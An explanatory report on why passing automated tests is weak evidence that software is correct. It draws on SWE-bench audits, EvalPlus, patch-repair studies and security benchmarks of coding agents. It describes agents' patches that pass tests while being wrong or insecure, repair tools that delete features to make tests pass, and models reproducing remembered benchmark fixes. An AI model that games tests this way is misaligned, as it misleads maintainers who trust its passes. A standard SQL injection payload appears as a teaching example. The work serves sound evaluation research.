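# Why passing automated tests is weaker evidence of good software than it appears

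## What a passing test shows, and why tests make software look cheap to verify

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Programmers once did this by hand, but now they mostly write tests, which are programs that repeat the comparison in seconds whenever someone changes the code. To propose a change, called a patch, someone opens a pull request asking the project's maintainers to accept it. The maintainers decide what goes in, but many projects run their tests on every patch before a person looks at it.

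Many patches now come from coding agents, language models that read, edit and run code over many steps with little supervision. An agent can produce patches faster than a maintainer can read them, so maintainers rely more on tests to check them. Some writers on AI argue that software is easy to verify because tests let a computer accept or reject a change in seconds. They add that easily verified work is what AI will learn soonest and what people can most readily hand over. How far this argument holds depends on what a passing test shows.

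### One function and three tests

The function below, in the programming language Python, should return the number of days in a given month.

```python
def days_in_month(year, month):
    if month < 1 or month > 12:
        raise ValueError("month must be 1 to 12")
    if month == 2:
        if year % 4 == 0:
            return 29
        return 28
    if month in (4, 6, 9, 11):
        return 30
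    return 31
```

Here are three tests for it.

```python
def test_january():
    assert days_in_month(2026, 1) == 31

def test_april():
    assert days_in_month(2026, 4) == 30

def test_leap_february():
    assert days_in_month(2024, 2) == 29
```

Each test runs the function on one input. The line that begins with `assert` is the assertion, which compares the result with an expected value and reports a failure if the two differ. All three tests pass. Together they make a test suite, though a real suite may hold thousands of tests.

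The programmer may have taken the expected values 31, 30 and 29 from a wall calendar, or perhaps from memory. In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether an observed behaviour is right, and in a test the oracle is the expected result. The specification is the full statement of what the software must do, whether written down or only in the mind of the person who asked for it. Suppose the specification here is to return the number of days in any month of the Gregorian calendar.

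The function is wrong by that specification. In the Gregorian calendar, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so February 2100 has 28 days, but the function returns 29. None of the tests covers a century year. This is a false pass, meaning that the code passes the tests but does not meet the specification.

The oracle can also be wrong. A programmer who believes that every fourth year is a leap year might add a test that expects 29 days in February 2100. The faulty function would pass this test and a correct one would fail it. When tests reject acceptable code like this, the result is a false fail. Code is also right or wrong only relative to a specification. The faulty function would be correct in a payroll system that only handles dates from 1901 to 2099, because every fourth year in that range is a leap year. A test suite checks only a few of the cases a specification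 covers.

For anything larger than a calendar function, the untested inputs far outnumber the tested ones. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) gave the example of a computer at his university that was documented as correctly multiplying any two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every possible multiplication to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones a program would use. A tester who tries a sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

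Dijkstra said this about mechanisms tested as black boxes, where the tester looks only at inputs and outputs. His remedy was to look inside and to build programs whose structure lets a person reason about why they work. He also noted that if each of N components is correct with probability q, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly q^N. Even if each of a hundred components has a 99% chance of being correct, the whole program has only about a 37% chance.

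*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay on the maxim, gives two exceptions to it. If a function accepts only finitely many inputs, testing them all proves it correct, and even when the inputs are infinite, tests prove the absence of bugs on the inputs tested. The calendar function comes close to the finite case because leap years repeat in a 400-year cycle, or 4,800 months. A computer can run the function on all of those months in well under a second, but somebody has to supply the correct answer for each one. If the answers come from another program with the same leap-year error, all 4,800 tests will pass on wrong code.

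### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Researchers who measure AI systems have adopted tests as the way to decide whether code is correct because tests run quickly. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of the same name that has shaped most later measurements of coding agents. The benchmark uses coding tasks partly because solutions can be "easily verified by running unit tests", which each check a small part of a program.

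They began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub) and that changed the project's test files. They split each pull request into its tests and the remaining changes, which served as a reference solution. Then they ran the tests before and after applying that solution, and kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed tasks whose tests called functions or classes that the human fix had introduced, since nobody could guess such names from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks.

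A model receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the new tests. Those are held-out tests, which serve only to judge the result, whereas the tests already in the project are visible tests that an agent can run while it works. Grading then goes as follows:

1. The grading script restores the project to its state before the human fix and installs it.
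2. It adds the tests from the original pull request.
3. It applies the model's patch. A patch that will not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its format, scores zero.
4. It runs the test files that the pull request had changed and records the outcome of each test.
5. It compares the outcomes with two lists. FAIL_TO_PASS holds the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and PASS_TO_PASS holds those that passed both times. The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing outcome counts as a failure.

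The FAIL_TO_PASS tests check whether the patch solved the issue, and the PASS_TO_PASS tests check whether it broke anything that used to work. The median task has 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests but only one FAIL_TO_PASS test, in a codebase of about 400,000 lines. In 60% of tasks, only one test checks whether the issue was solved.

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) applies the official protocol and points out that a fix that solves half the bug, or solves it but breaks something else, scores the same as no fix. Newer benchmarks have kept the basic design. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors that cover Java and other languages, issues with images, and longer tasks.

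Although the scoring is strict, the construction of a task establishes only that the unchanged project fails the tests and the maintainers' own fix passes them. Those are two of the many programs a model might submit. We still don't know whether the tests would reject a fix that handles only the example in the bug report, or accept a sound fix that works differently. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined a 500-task subset from which human annotators had removed unclear or badly tested tasks. They thought its error rate was relatively low but warned that a patch might pass while adding bugs that no test covers, so published scores might be too high. Several teams have since audited the benchmark and related ones, as the references in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) show.

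### A pass as evidence

Since a pass does not prove that code is correct, it is better to treat it as evidence and ask how far it should move a reader's confidence. The answer depends on three quantities:

- p, the chance that the code is correct, as estimated before anyone runs the tests
- s, the chance that correct code passes
- f, the chance that incorrect code passes

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

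P(correct given pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the share of all patches that are correct and pass. The denominator adds the share that are incorrect but pass. Suppose there are 1,000 patches, with the invented but not absurd values p = 0.6, s = 0.95 and f = 0.3. Of the 600 correct patches, 570 pass, and of the 400 incorrect ones, 120 pass. So 570 of the 690 passing patches are correct. Passing the tests raises the probability that a patch is correct from 60% to about 83%, but about one in six accepted patches is still wrong.

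Holding p and s where they are and changing only f gives the following.

| f, the chance that incorrect code passes | P(correct given pass) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 0.93 |
| 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

In the bottom row, incorrect code passes as often as correct code does, so a pass leaves confidence at the original 60%. At the top of the table, f must be about 0.014 to keep wrong patches to one in a hundred of those accepted. Improving s does much less to make a pass stronger evidence. With f at 0.3, a suite that never rejected correct code would raise confidence after a pass only from 0.826 to 0.833. A higher s instead reduces the number of correct patches that are thrown away, which in the example was 30 of the 310 rejected.

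The prior chance p also matters, and it depends on who wrote the code. If a careful programmer gets 90% of patches right before testing, a pass from the same suite raises confidence to 97%. If a weaker author gets 20% right, a pass raises it only to 44%. Some of a suite's good record over the years may therefore be due to the people whose patches it checked.

The value of f depends on how the incorrect code goes wrong, so it is not a fixed property of the test suite. The three calendar tests would catch a function that returned 30 for every month, but they would miss one that mishandles century years, and rerunning them would not help. A hundred more tests of January in ordinary years would leave f unchanged, because additional tests lower f only if they fail on wrong programs that the existing tests let through.

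Nobody can work out f from a pass rate either. In the example, 69% of patches pass. That would happen if about 73% of the patches were correct and no incorrect one ever passed, or if only 40% were correct and a little over half of the incorrect ones passed. Confidence in a passing patch would be 100% in the first case and 55% in the second. Telling these cases apart requires checking a sample of passing patches by a better method than the tests, which takes money and time that the suite's running time does not include.

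### The verification-cost account

This report uses "the verification-cost account" for the view that AI learns and takes over work soonest where its output is easy to check. Verification cost is what it takes to learn, to a stated level of confidence, whether a piece of work is acceptable. Several authors have proposed versions of this account, and they do not all make the same claim.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei observed that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The mechanism is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. A check that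 a computer can run can serve as the reward.

Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable in this sense. The first three are that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, and many checks can run at the same time. The fourth is low noise, meaning that verification is "as tightly correlated to the solution quality as possible". The fifth is that solutions are easy to rank by quality, although he also accepts averaging many pass-or-fail results.

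One of his main examples is software. Writing the code behind a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, he says, while checking that it works "can be done quickly by any layperson". A layperson can quickly check the things they would think to try, such as posting a photograph and seeing it appear, but a few minutes of this will not show whether the site loses one photograph in a million. Like the three calendar tests, these checks have a good oracle for only a few inputs.

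Wei is more careful elsewhere in the same essay, where he says that for some data-processing programs, following another person's code and confirming that it works takes as long as writing it. He grants that checking code by reading it is tedious, and says that "test cases with ample coverage", like those behind the programming exercises on the site LeetCode, make checking quick. He presents creating such tests as work done in advance to make later checks easier. On that reading, software becomes easy to verify after someone has written good tests, which may take a lot of work for a large program with a vague specification.

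Andrej Karpathy's essay *Verifiability* (November 2025) makes a similar argument with fewer conditions. He wrote that older software automated what people could specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. A model can practise a task if its environment is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process can reward each attempt). He lists code among the tasks that progress fastest for this reason. None of the three conditions requires the reward to be accurate. A suite of three calendar tests meets all of them, and a model could train on it until it produced the century-year bug every time.

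Results since then give the account considerable support as a prediction about training. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023 resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench issues. By June 2025, Claude 3.7 with custom tooling had reached 70.2% on the cleaner and probably easier 500-task subset (Brand and Denain). These figures are pass rates, so by themselves they don't show whether the code got better or a larger share of the passes were false. But people who use the agents also report a change. Karpathy remarked in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison 2026, a programmer's weblog). That is one practitioner's impression, with what he called a number of asterisks, but it doesn't rest on benchmark tests.

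Being able to train a model on a task is a different matter from being able to delegate the task safely. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the second question with an economic model published in February 2026. For each task they compare two costs with two limits. The cost to automate, c_A, falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and its limit is w, the wage of the person who would otherwise do the work. The cost to verify, c_H, has as its limit B, the verification budget, which is the most that anyone would pay for assurance about that task. Deployment counts as safe only when both conditions hold:

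c_A < w and c_H < B

A task that is cheap to automate but expensive to verify falls into the paper's "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms have an incentive to deploy agents even though nobody can afford to check their work. If automating a task still costs more than paying people to do it, people keep doing it, whether or not others can afford to verify the work. The model is theoretical, and the paper includes no estimates of these costs for software or any other trade.

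Their formula for the cost to verify is the part that bears most on tests:

c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

Here w is the verifier's wage, S_nm is the verifier's stock of experience, and t_fb is the feedback latency, the time until the truth about an outcome is known. An expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it, so experience lowers the cost, though experts also charge more. Catalini and colleagues count the whole period during which an error could go undetected, because someone is liable for it throughout. They put the latency at milliseconds for a compiler error (the message a computer returns when code is malformed) and years for a venture-capital investment.

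The feedback latency of a software defect can be short or long, depending on which event counts as the feedback. Suppose a verifier costs $100 an hour, S_nm is 1 and the budget B is $500. If a one-minute test run reveals the defect, verification costs $1.67, well within the budget. If the defect is revealed only when a customer encounters it three months later, after about 500 working hours, the same formula gives $50,000. The calendar function's tests finish in milliseconds, but its error may stay hidden until someone enters a date in 2100. In the model, an automatic check such as a unit test is part of execution, and verification covers only what that check leaves out.

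The argument that software is easy to verify depends on treating test results as the truth about the code. Tests meet most of Wei's conditions because they are fast, can run by the thousand in parallel, and give a pass or fail that everyone can agree on. His fourth condition, low noise, amounts to requiring that s be close to 1 and f close to 0. The word "noise" may mislead, because random errors average out over many attempts, while a test suite that doesn't cover century years will miss errors in handling them on every attempt. How closely do the tests that people and agents rely on in practice track the quality of the software?

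## Wrong behaviour that the tests never exercise

A test suite can miss a fault because no test uses the input that triggers it, as with the century years in the calendar function. It can also run the faulty code and still pass if the assertion checks too little. And a patch can break another part of the program that the tests don't cover. One small patch to Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, passed its tests for more than one of these reasons.

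### A test that only asks whether a flush occurred

Programs often hold text in a buffer, a temporary store in memory, and send it in batches. Flushing the buffer sends whatever is waiting. Django's command-line tools write through an object, `OutputWrapper`, which passes text to an underlying output such as the terminal. According to one bug report, calling `flush()` on the wrapper did not flush the underlying output, so a message such as "Working..." could stay in the buffer until the job finished.

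Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gave this issue to two small coding models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2 24B. Qwen changed the method that writes text. In simplified form, its patch was:

```python
def write(self, text):
    self._out.write(text)
    self._out.flush()
```

Devstral supplied the missing flush method:

```python
def flush(self):
    if hasattr(self._out, "flush"):
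        self._out.flush()
```

Django's own test for the fix replaces the underlying flush with a mock, a stand-in that records whether anything has called it. The test then does roughly this:

```python
out.write("Working...")
out.flush()
out.write("OK")
assert underlying_flush.called
```

With Qwen's patch in place, the test runs as follows:

1. The program writes "Working...". Because of the patch, the write also calls the underlying flush, and the mock records the call.
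2. The test calls the wrapper's `flush()`. The patch left this method alone, so nothing reaches the underlying output.
3. The program writes "OK", which causes a second underlying flush.
4. The assertion asks whether anything has called the underlying flush. Both writes did, so the test passes.

Gao traced each flush to the line that caused it and ran two more checks. One cleared the mock's record after a write and called `flush()` on its own. The other gave the wrapper an output object that can write but has no flush method, a kind of object Django had previously accepted.

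| Code | Django's test | Explicit flush reaches the output | Accepts an output without a flush method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | fails | no | yes |
| Django's own fix | passes | yes | yes |
| Qwen's patch | passes | no | no |
| Devstral's patch | passes | yes | yes |

People could disagree about how much the broken flush matters. If every write flushes, no text written through the wrapper stays buffered, and a person watching the terminal might notice nothing wrong. The failure in the last column is harder to excuse, because Qwen's patch raises an error on an output that worked before.

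Even with correct code, the assertion did not depend on the explicit `flush()` call it was meant to check. When Gao deleted that call from the test, Django's own fix still passed, probably because Python closes the wrapper when the program has finished with it, and closing it flushes the output. The test would have caught Qwen's patch if it had cleared the record just before calling `flush()` and read it immediately afterwards.

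This example covers one issue and one distinct patch, since both of Qwen's attempts produced the same code. The models are also far smaller than the leading ones. Gao chose tasks that might show such effects, doesn't estimate how common the effects are, and has not yet released the experimental records. But people wrote the test, and the same patch from any author would pass it.

### Plausible patches and correct patches

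Researchers ran into this problem with automatic repair tools years before language models could repair software. One such tool, GenProg, takes a program with a known defect and makes many small changes to it, deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the program. It keeps a change if the tests then pass. Earlier papers credited GenProg with fixing 55 of 105 defects in C programs.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches for both plausibility and correctness. They called a patch plausible if the program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it eliminated the defect, so a plausible but incorrect patch is a false pass.

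For 37 of the 55 defects, none of GenProg's patches was even plausible. Some of the acceptance tests had checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which usually means it finished normally, and not whether its output was right. A program that quit immediately without doing anything could pass such a test. GenProg had a correct patch for 2 of the remaining 18 defects.

Most of the plausible patches removed the faulty feature instead of repairing it. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches amounted to a single deletion, such as cutting a block of code or inserting an early return. If a lightly tested feature makes a program crash, removing the feature stops the crash and may not make any test fail. Some deletions also removed important checks and created new security holes. To show how little a patch had to do to pass the tests, the researchers built Kali,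 a tool that only removes functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many as GenProg in both cases.

They also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and new tests that exposed its earlier mistakes, and it produced no patches. The stronger tests rejected wrong code, but GenProg's search was too weak to find correct code. However, 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the program did, so there was no bug to fix. The human patches for the same programs were typically correct. A test suite may be good enough for developers who understand the program and are trying to fix it, yet accept mostly wrong patches from a tool guided only by which tests pass.

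Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015, used held-out tests to look for damage that the original tests missed. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had written for a first-year course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers built the other, mostly with an automatic tool, to cover every branch of a model solution. The researchers used GenProg and a similar tool to repair each program with one suite, then checked the result with the other.

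Many patches passed the tests that the tool had used but broke behaviour that only the other suite checked. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Suites that ran more of the program's code led to better patches, and the instructor's suites led to better patches than the generated ones. Students who fixed their own programs made the same kind of mistake, and the tools did no worse than the students. The reference versions of these programs are 13 to 24 lines long, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size in large projects.

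### More inputs for the same functions

The first benchmarks for language models that write code also relied on small suites. HumanEval, one of the most widely used, has 164 short Python problems with an average of 9.6 tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system that raised the average to 764 tests, about 80 times as many.

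For each problem, ChatGPT read the reference solution and suggested about 30 difficult inputs. A program then made small changes to those inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about a thousand more. Writing out the expected result for each input would have taken far too long, so the reference solution's answer was treated as correct, and a model's function failed if it gave a different one.

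GPT-4 passed 88.4% of the problems with the original tests and 76.2% with the enlarged suite, so 20 of the 145 solutions that the original tests accepted, or about one in seven, were wrong. ChatGPT fell from 73.2% to 63.4%, losing a similar share of its accepted solutions. Almost every result for the 26 models went down, but by different amounts, and two open models that had ranked no higher than ChatGPT overtook it.

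One of ChatGPT's wrong solutions passed every original test. The function had to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order and without duplicates. ChatGPT's code sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, a Python collection that does not preserve order. Sets of small whole numbers often come out in ascending order anyway, as they did in those tests. But when both lists contain 6, 8 and 1, the standard Python interpreter puts the 8 first.

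These models are long out of date, and the figure of one in seven is weak evidence about code written today. The more lasting result is that tests chosen partly because they had failed wrong code caught many more wrong solutions than tests chosen for branch coverage. Liu and colleagues looked for small subsets of the 764 tests that would do nearly the same job. One subset, with about 11 tests per problem, ran every branch of the reference solution that the full suite ran. GPT-4 still scored 86.0% on it, so those tests caught only about 4 of the 20 wrong solutions. Another subset had about 16 tests per problem, chosen partly because they had failed wrong code from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, so those tests caught about 17 of the 20.

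Coverage had helped Smith and colleagues' repair tools, but a test can run a faulty line without using a value that makes it go wrong. The calendar function's leap-year test, for example, runs the faulty line and still passes. Finding most of the faults doesn't take hundreds of tests if somebody knows what sort of mistakes to look for.

Liu and colleagues also found 18 defects in the reference solutions, affecting 11% of the problems. One function meant to check whether a date is valid rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. None of the original tests included a date that revealed the mistake. A correct function would have failed on that date if its output had been compared with the reference's, so the researchers rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them to judge other code.

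In larger programs, behaviour can depend on earlier calls and on timing, as well as on the values passed to a function. Gao examined a known fault in zstd, a library for compressing data. The first call to decode an empty piece of data requested four bytes of memory when it should have requested none. After a warm-up, the same call requested none, so a test that warmed up the decoder first would never find the fault. In a component of the database system Neon, a clean-up job could begin after the shutdown procedure had reported that all the work was finished. Gao had to pause the program at one particular point between two operations to make this happen. Neither fault came from a coding agent, but a patch from any author could contain a similar one.

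### Retesting patches that had passed SWE-bench

Adding inputs is harder for a large project than for a short function, because someone has to work out where the tests belong and what they must load before they can run. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to do this for two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite (300 fairly self-contained tasks) and Verified (500 human-checked tasks). The model found the relevant files, functions and lines and wrote new tests for each issue. The researchers then ran these tests on the human fix and on agents' patches that had already passed the original tests. When the results differed, two researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

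Their example comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The issue asked that a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its x and y data. The original test had values missing from both columns. An agent from IBM removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the remaining columns had different lengths. That passed the original test, but the function stopped with an error when a value was missing from x alone. If x and y were each missing a value in different rows, the columns would pass the length check even though their points no longer matched.

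Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 23 in SWE-bench Lite and 26 in SWE-bench Verified, with some in both. The new tests rejected 170 of the 599 patches that had passed on the Lite tasks (28.4%) and 92 of the 584 that had passed on the Verified tasks (15.7%). In total, the study reports 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had marked as passing, but missing tests do not account for all of them.

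The remainder came from the program that reads the test results. SWE-bench searches the printed log for each test's name and outcome, and it misread names that spanned multiple lines. In one Django task, it mistook "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. Fixing this program exposed 64 wrongly accepted patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests also caught. A suite may contain the right test and still let a wrong patch through if the program misreads the result. GenProg's scripts had failed in a similar way ten years earlier.

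After both corrections, 18 of the 44 entries on the Lite leaderboard changed rank, as did 11 of the 45 on Verified. The scores changed much less. The top two entries on Verified fell from 55.0% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%. Entries on Lite lost an average of four patches each, or 1.3 percentage points. The scores that Yu and colleagues list imply that the Lite entries had about 3,450 passing patches in total, so the 176 wrong ones make up about 5%. That is enough to reorder agents with close scores, but not to change the general picture of their progress much.

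The true share of wrong patches was probably higher than 5%, because the method works only on tasks that at least one agent has passed and finds only the faults for which one language model wrote a suitable test. Missing tests are also harder for reviewers to notice than unreasonable ones. The 26 weak tasks in Verified had passed a review by 93 professional developers, whose main concerns were tests that were too specific and issues that were too vague.

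### Damage outside the tests that were run

A patch can solve the reported issue and break something else. In another of Gao's cases, Qwen fixed a fault in how Django sorts records in descending order by primary key, the value that identifies each record. The patch passed all six final checks, but it had also deleted a return statement, so Django stopped following the documented order when it sorted by a related record. If that order put the highest rating first, Django now sorted by key instead and could put a low-rated record at the top.

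Django already had tests that would catch this, but they weren't among the six checks. In pytest, a tool for running Python tests, Qwen and Devstral both wrote the same faulty patch for a problem with recorded warnings. The patch passed the two checks visible to the models but failed a wider selection of pytest's existing tests.

SWE-bench has this weakness by design because it grades a patch only on the test files that the original pull request changed. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), ignoring the other test files makes agents look significantly better than they are. A project that runs its full test suite on every pull request would catch any damage its existing tests cover, so this part of the benchmark's error need not affect ordinary development.

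The same study then looked for faults that the developers' tests would miss. Its tool, PatchDiff, generates tests on which the program behaves differently with a passing patch than with the human fix. These tests can reveal changes that have little to do with the issue, which a test written for the issue would probably miss. A difference doesn't prove that the agent's patch is wrong, because the specification may allow both behaviours, or the human fix may itself be faulty. Deciding which version is right requires knowing what the software should do, so the researchers had to judge separately whether the patches that behaved differently were correct. They concluded that some were not, and recommended removing those patches before reporting scores.

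### Tests that reject sound code

Tests also sometimes fail correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from the benchmark that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of about 82 tasks (59.4%).

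In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the solution that were not in the issue. For example, the tests for one task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors, load a function called `get_annotation`, which the human fix had introduced. An agent could solve the issue without a function of that name, and its patch would still fail. OpenAI had created Verified in 2024 partly to filter out tasks like this one, but missed it.

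In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task never asked for. For example, one task came from a pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three issues in one function. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three. The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the audit was well placed to find false fails but likely to miss false passes. The 59.4% therefore doesn't apply to the full benchmark or measure how often wrong patches passed. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, because false fails lower its own models' scores. However, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, has also labelled the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified*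 page.

Some models passed these unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from Django's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. So an unfair test can lower the score of a model that wasn't trained on the solution and give an advantage to one that was.

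OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated those tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which was that 200 of them, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and together identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

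Low coverage is the only fault in the "broken" category that mainly produces false passes. The tests check too little of the requested feature, so they accept an incomplete fix. The agents' review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers chose it as the main problem for 9.4%. The other faults are overly strict tests, descriptions that leave out something the tests require, and descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour. These mostly cause false fails, and they make up well over half of the broken tasks by either count.

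The two reviews disagree by more than a factor of two about low coverage, which suggests that even people and agents who study a task closely find it hard to judge whether its tests are sufficient. Yu and colleagues report similar figures, 5.2% of the tasks in Verified and 7.7% in Lite. All of these figures are probably too low. The filter for SWE-bench Pro relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task whose tests accept everything produces few failures. The figures are also shares of tasks, not patches, and weak tests don't distort an agent's score on a task it solves correctly.

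A benchmark score can therefore be too low because of false fails and too high because of false passes or remembered solutions. The scores on SWE-bench Pro suggest that both happen. OpenAI gives the best pass rate on the public tasks as 80.3%. A model that failed every task the agents' review called broken could score at most 72.6%, so the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Low coverage could explain 4.1 percentage points of this. The rest must be tasks the model passed despite unfair tests or an incomplete or misleading description. It may have worked out what was missing from the surrounding code, guessed it, or remembered the original fix, and the pass rate would be the same in each case.

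## Security flaws in code that passes its functional tests

A functional test checks that a program works for a permitted use. To be secure, the program must also prevent harm from any input an attacker can choose. Ordinary users seldom send harmful inputs, so a program can serve them correctly for years and still contain a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker can exploit.

The function below looks up a customer's orders. It builds a query in SQL, the usual language for databases, by joining fixed text to the email address the customer typed.

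```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = "SELECT id, item FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Suppose the test database holds one order from Ana and one from Ben.

```python
def test_ana():
    assert find_orders(db, "ana@example.com") == [(1, "lamp")]

def test_unknown_customer():
    assert find_orders(db, "zoe@example.com") == []
```

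Both tests pass. But an attacker can type `' OR '1'='1` in place of an address, and the database then receives this query:

```sql
SELECT id, item FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The last condition is true for every row, so the function returns everybody's orders. Programmers call this SQL injection, because the database treats part of the attacker's text as a command. The usual defence is to send the query and the address separately:

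```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = "SELECT id, item FROM orders WHERE email = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (email,)).fetchall()
```

Now the database treats whatever the customer types as a value to look for. The two versions give the same results on both tests, so passing them is no evidence of which version the programmer wrote.

A functional test might expose the unsafe version by luck, if it happened to use an address like o'brien@example.com. The apostrophe would break the query, and a programmer who investigated the error would probably find the vulnerability. Other vulnerabilities don't affect the program's answers. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one in an agent's version of `verify_password()`, the Django function that checks a login. When an account has no usable password, Django performs a dummy calculation so that the refusal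 takes about as long as any other. The agent's version refused immediately. The answer was correct, but an attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames exist.

### Vulnerable patches from seven agent systems

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for patches of this kind, which they call silent failures. They put each patch through four levels of checking:

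1. The code parses without syntax errors.
2. Its imports work, its structure is valid and the available tests pass.
3. Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for known insecure patterns, finds nothing of high severity.
4. A risk score from 0 to 100 stays below 15. The score rises when the code takes outside input and also contains a dangerous operation, such as running a shell command. It is an estimate from patterns in the text, and nobody runs an attack.

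A patch that passed the first two levels and failed either of the others became a candidate for manual review. The researchers gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable results, of which 252 became candidates. One researcher read all 252 and confirmed 170 as silent failures, including 39 in which the agent had attempted a relevant defence but left a plausible way around it. The other 82 were false alarms. A second researcher independently judged whether the flaw was clear, partial or absent in 35 cases, and agreed with the first on 28.

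In 48% of the confirmed cases, the agent left out a necessary defence. One task involved a shell command built from outside input, which is open to injection like the order lookup. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the call that ran the command. The code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. In another 31% of cases, the agent introduced a new vulnerability, for instance by writing a password or signing key into the source code. In the remaining 21%, the code had a defence that an attacker could get around.

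The confirmed cases make up 16.5% of all results, but those results include patches that failed the first two levels, so the share among passing patches must be higher. Neither figure can be generalized to all agents, because the researchers chose tasks to reveal different kinds of failure and GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than current models. However, every task was about security, and the agents left these flaws in code they had been asked to make safe.

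### Two test suites for each task

Attacking a running program gives better evidence of a security flaw than looking for patterns in its code. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, SusVibes, that includes such attacks. They started with more than 20,000 published fixes for vulnerabilities and selected Python projects in which the maintainers had added tests along with the fix. For each task, they removed the vulnerable feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the security risk. They used the tests added with the fix as security tests and the project's earlier tests as functional tests. They kept a task only if the vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed code passed both.

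The benchmark now has 186 tasks. The agent framework SWE-agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on 57.0% of them and both the functional and security tests on 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. *BaxBench* (2025) had reported a similar problem in server applications that models wrote from scratch. It combined 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks, and even the leading models of the time rarely produced code that was both correct and secure.

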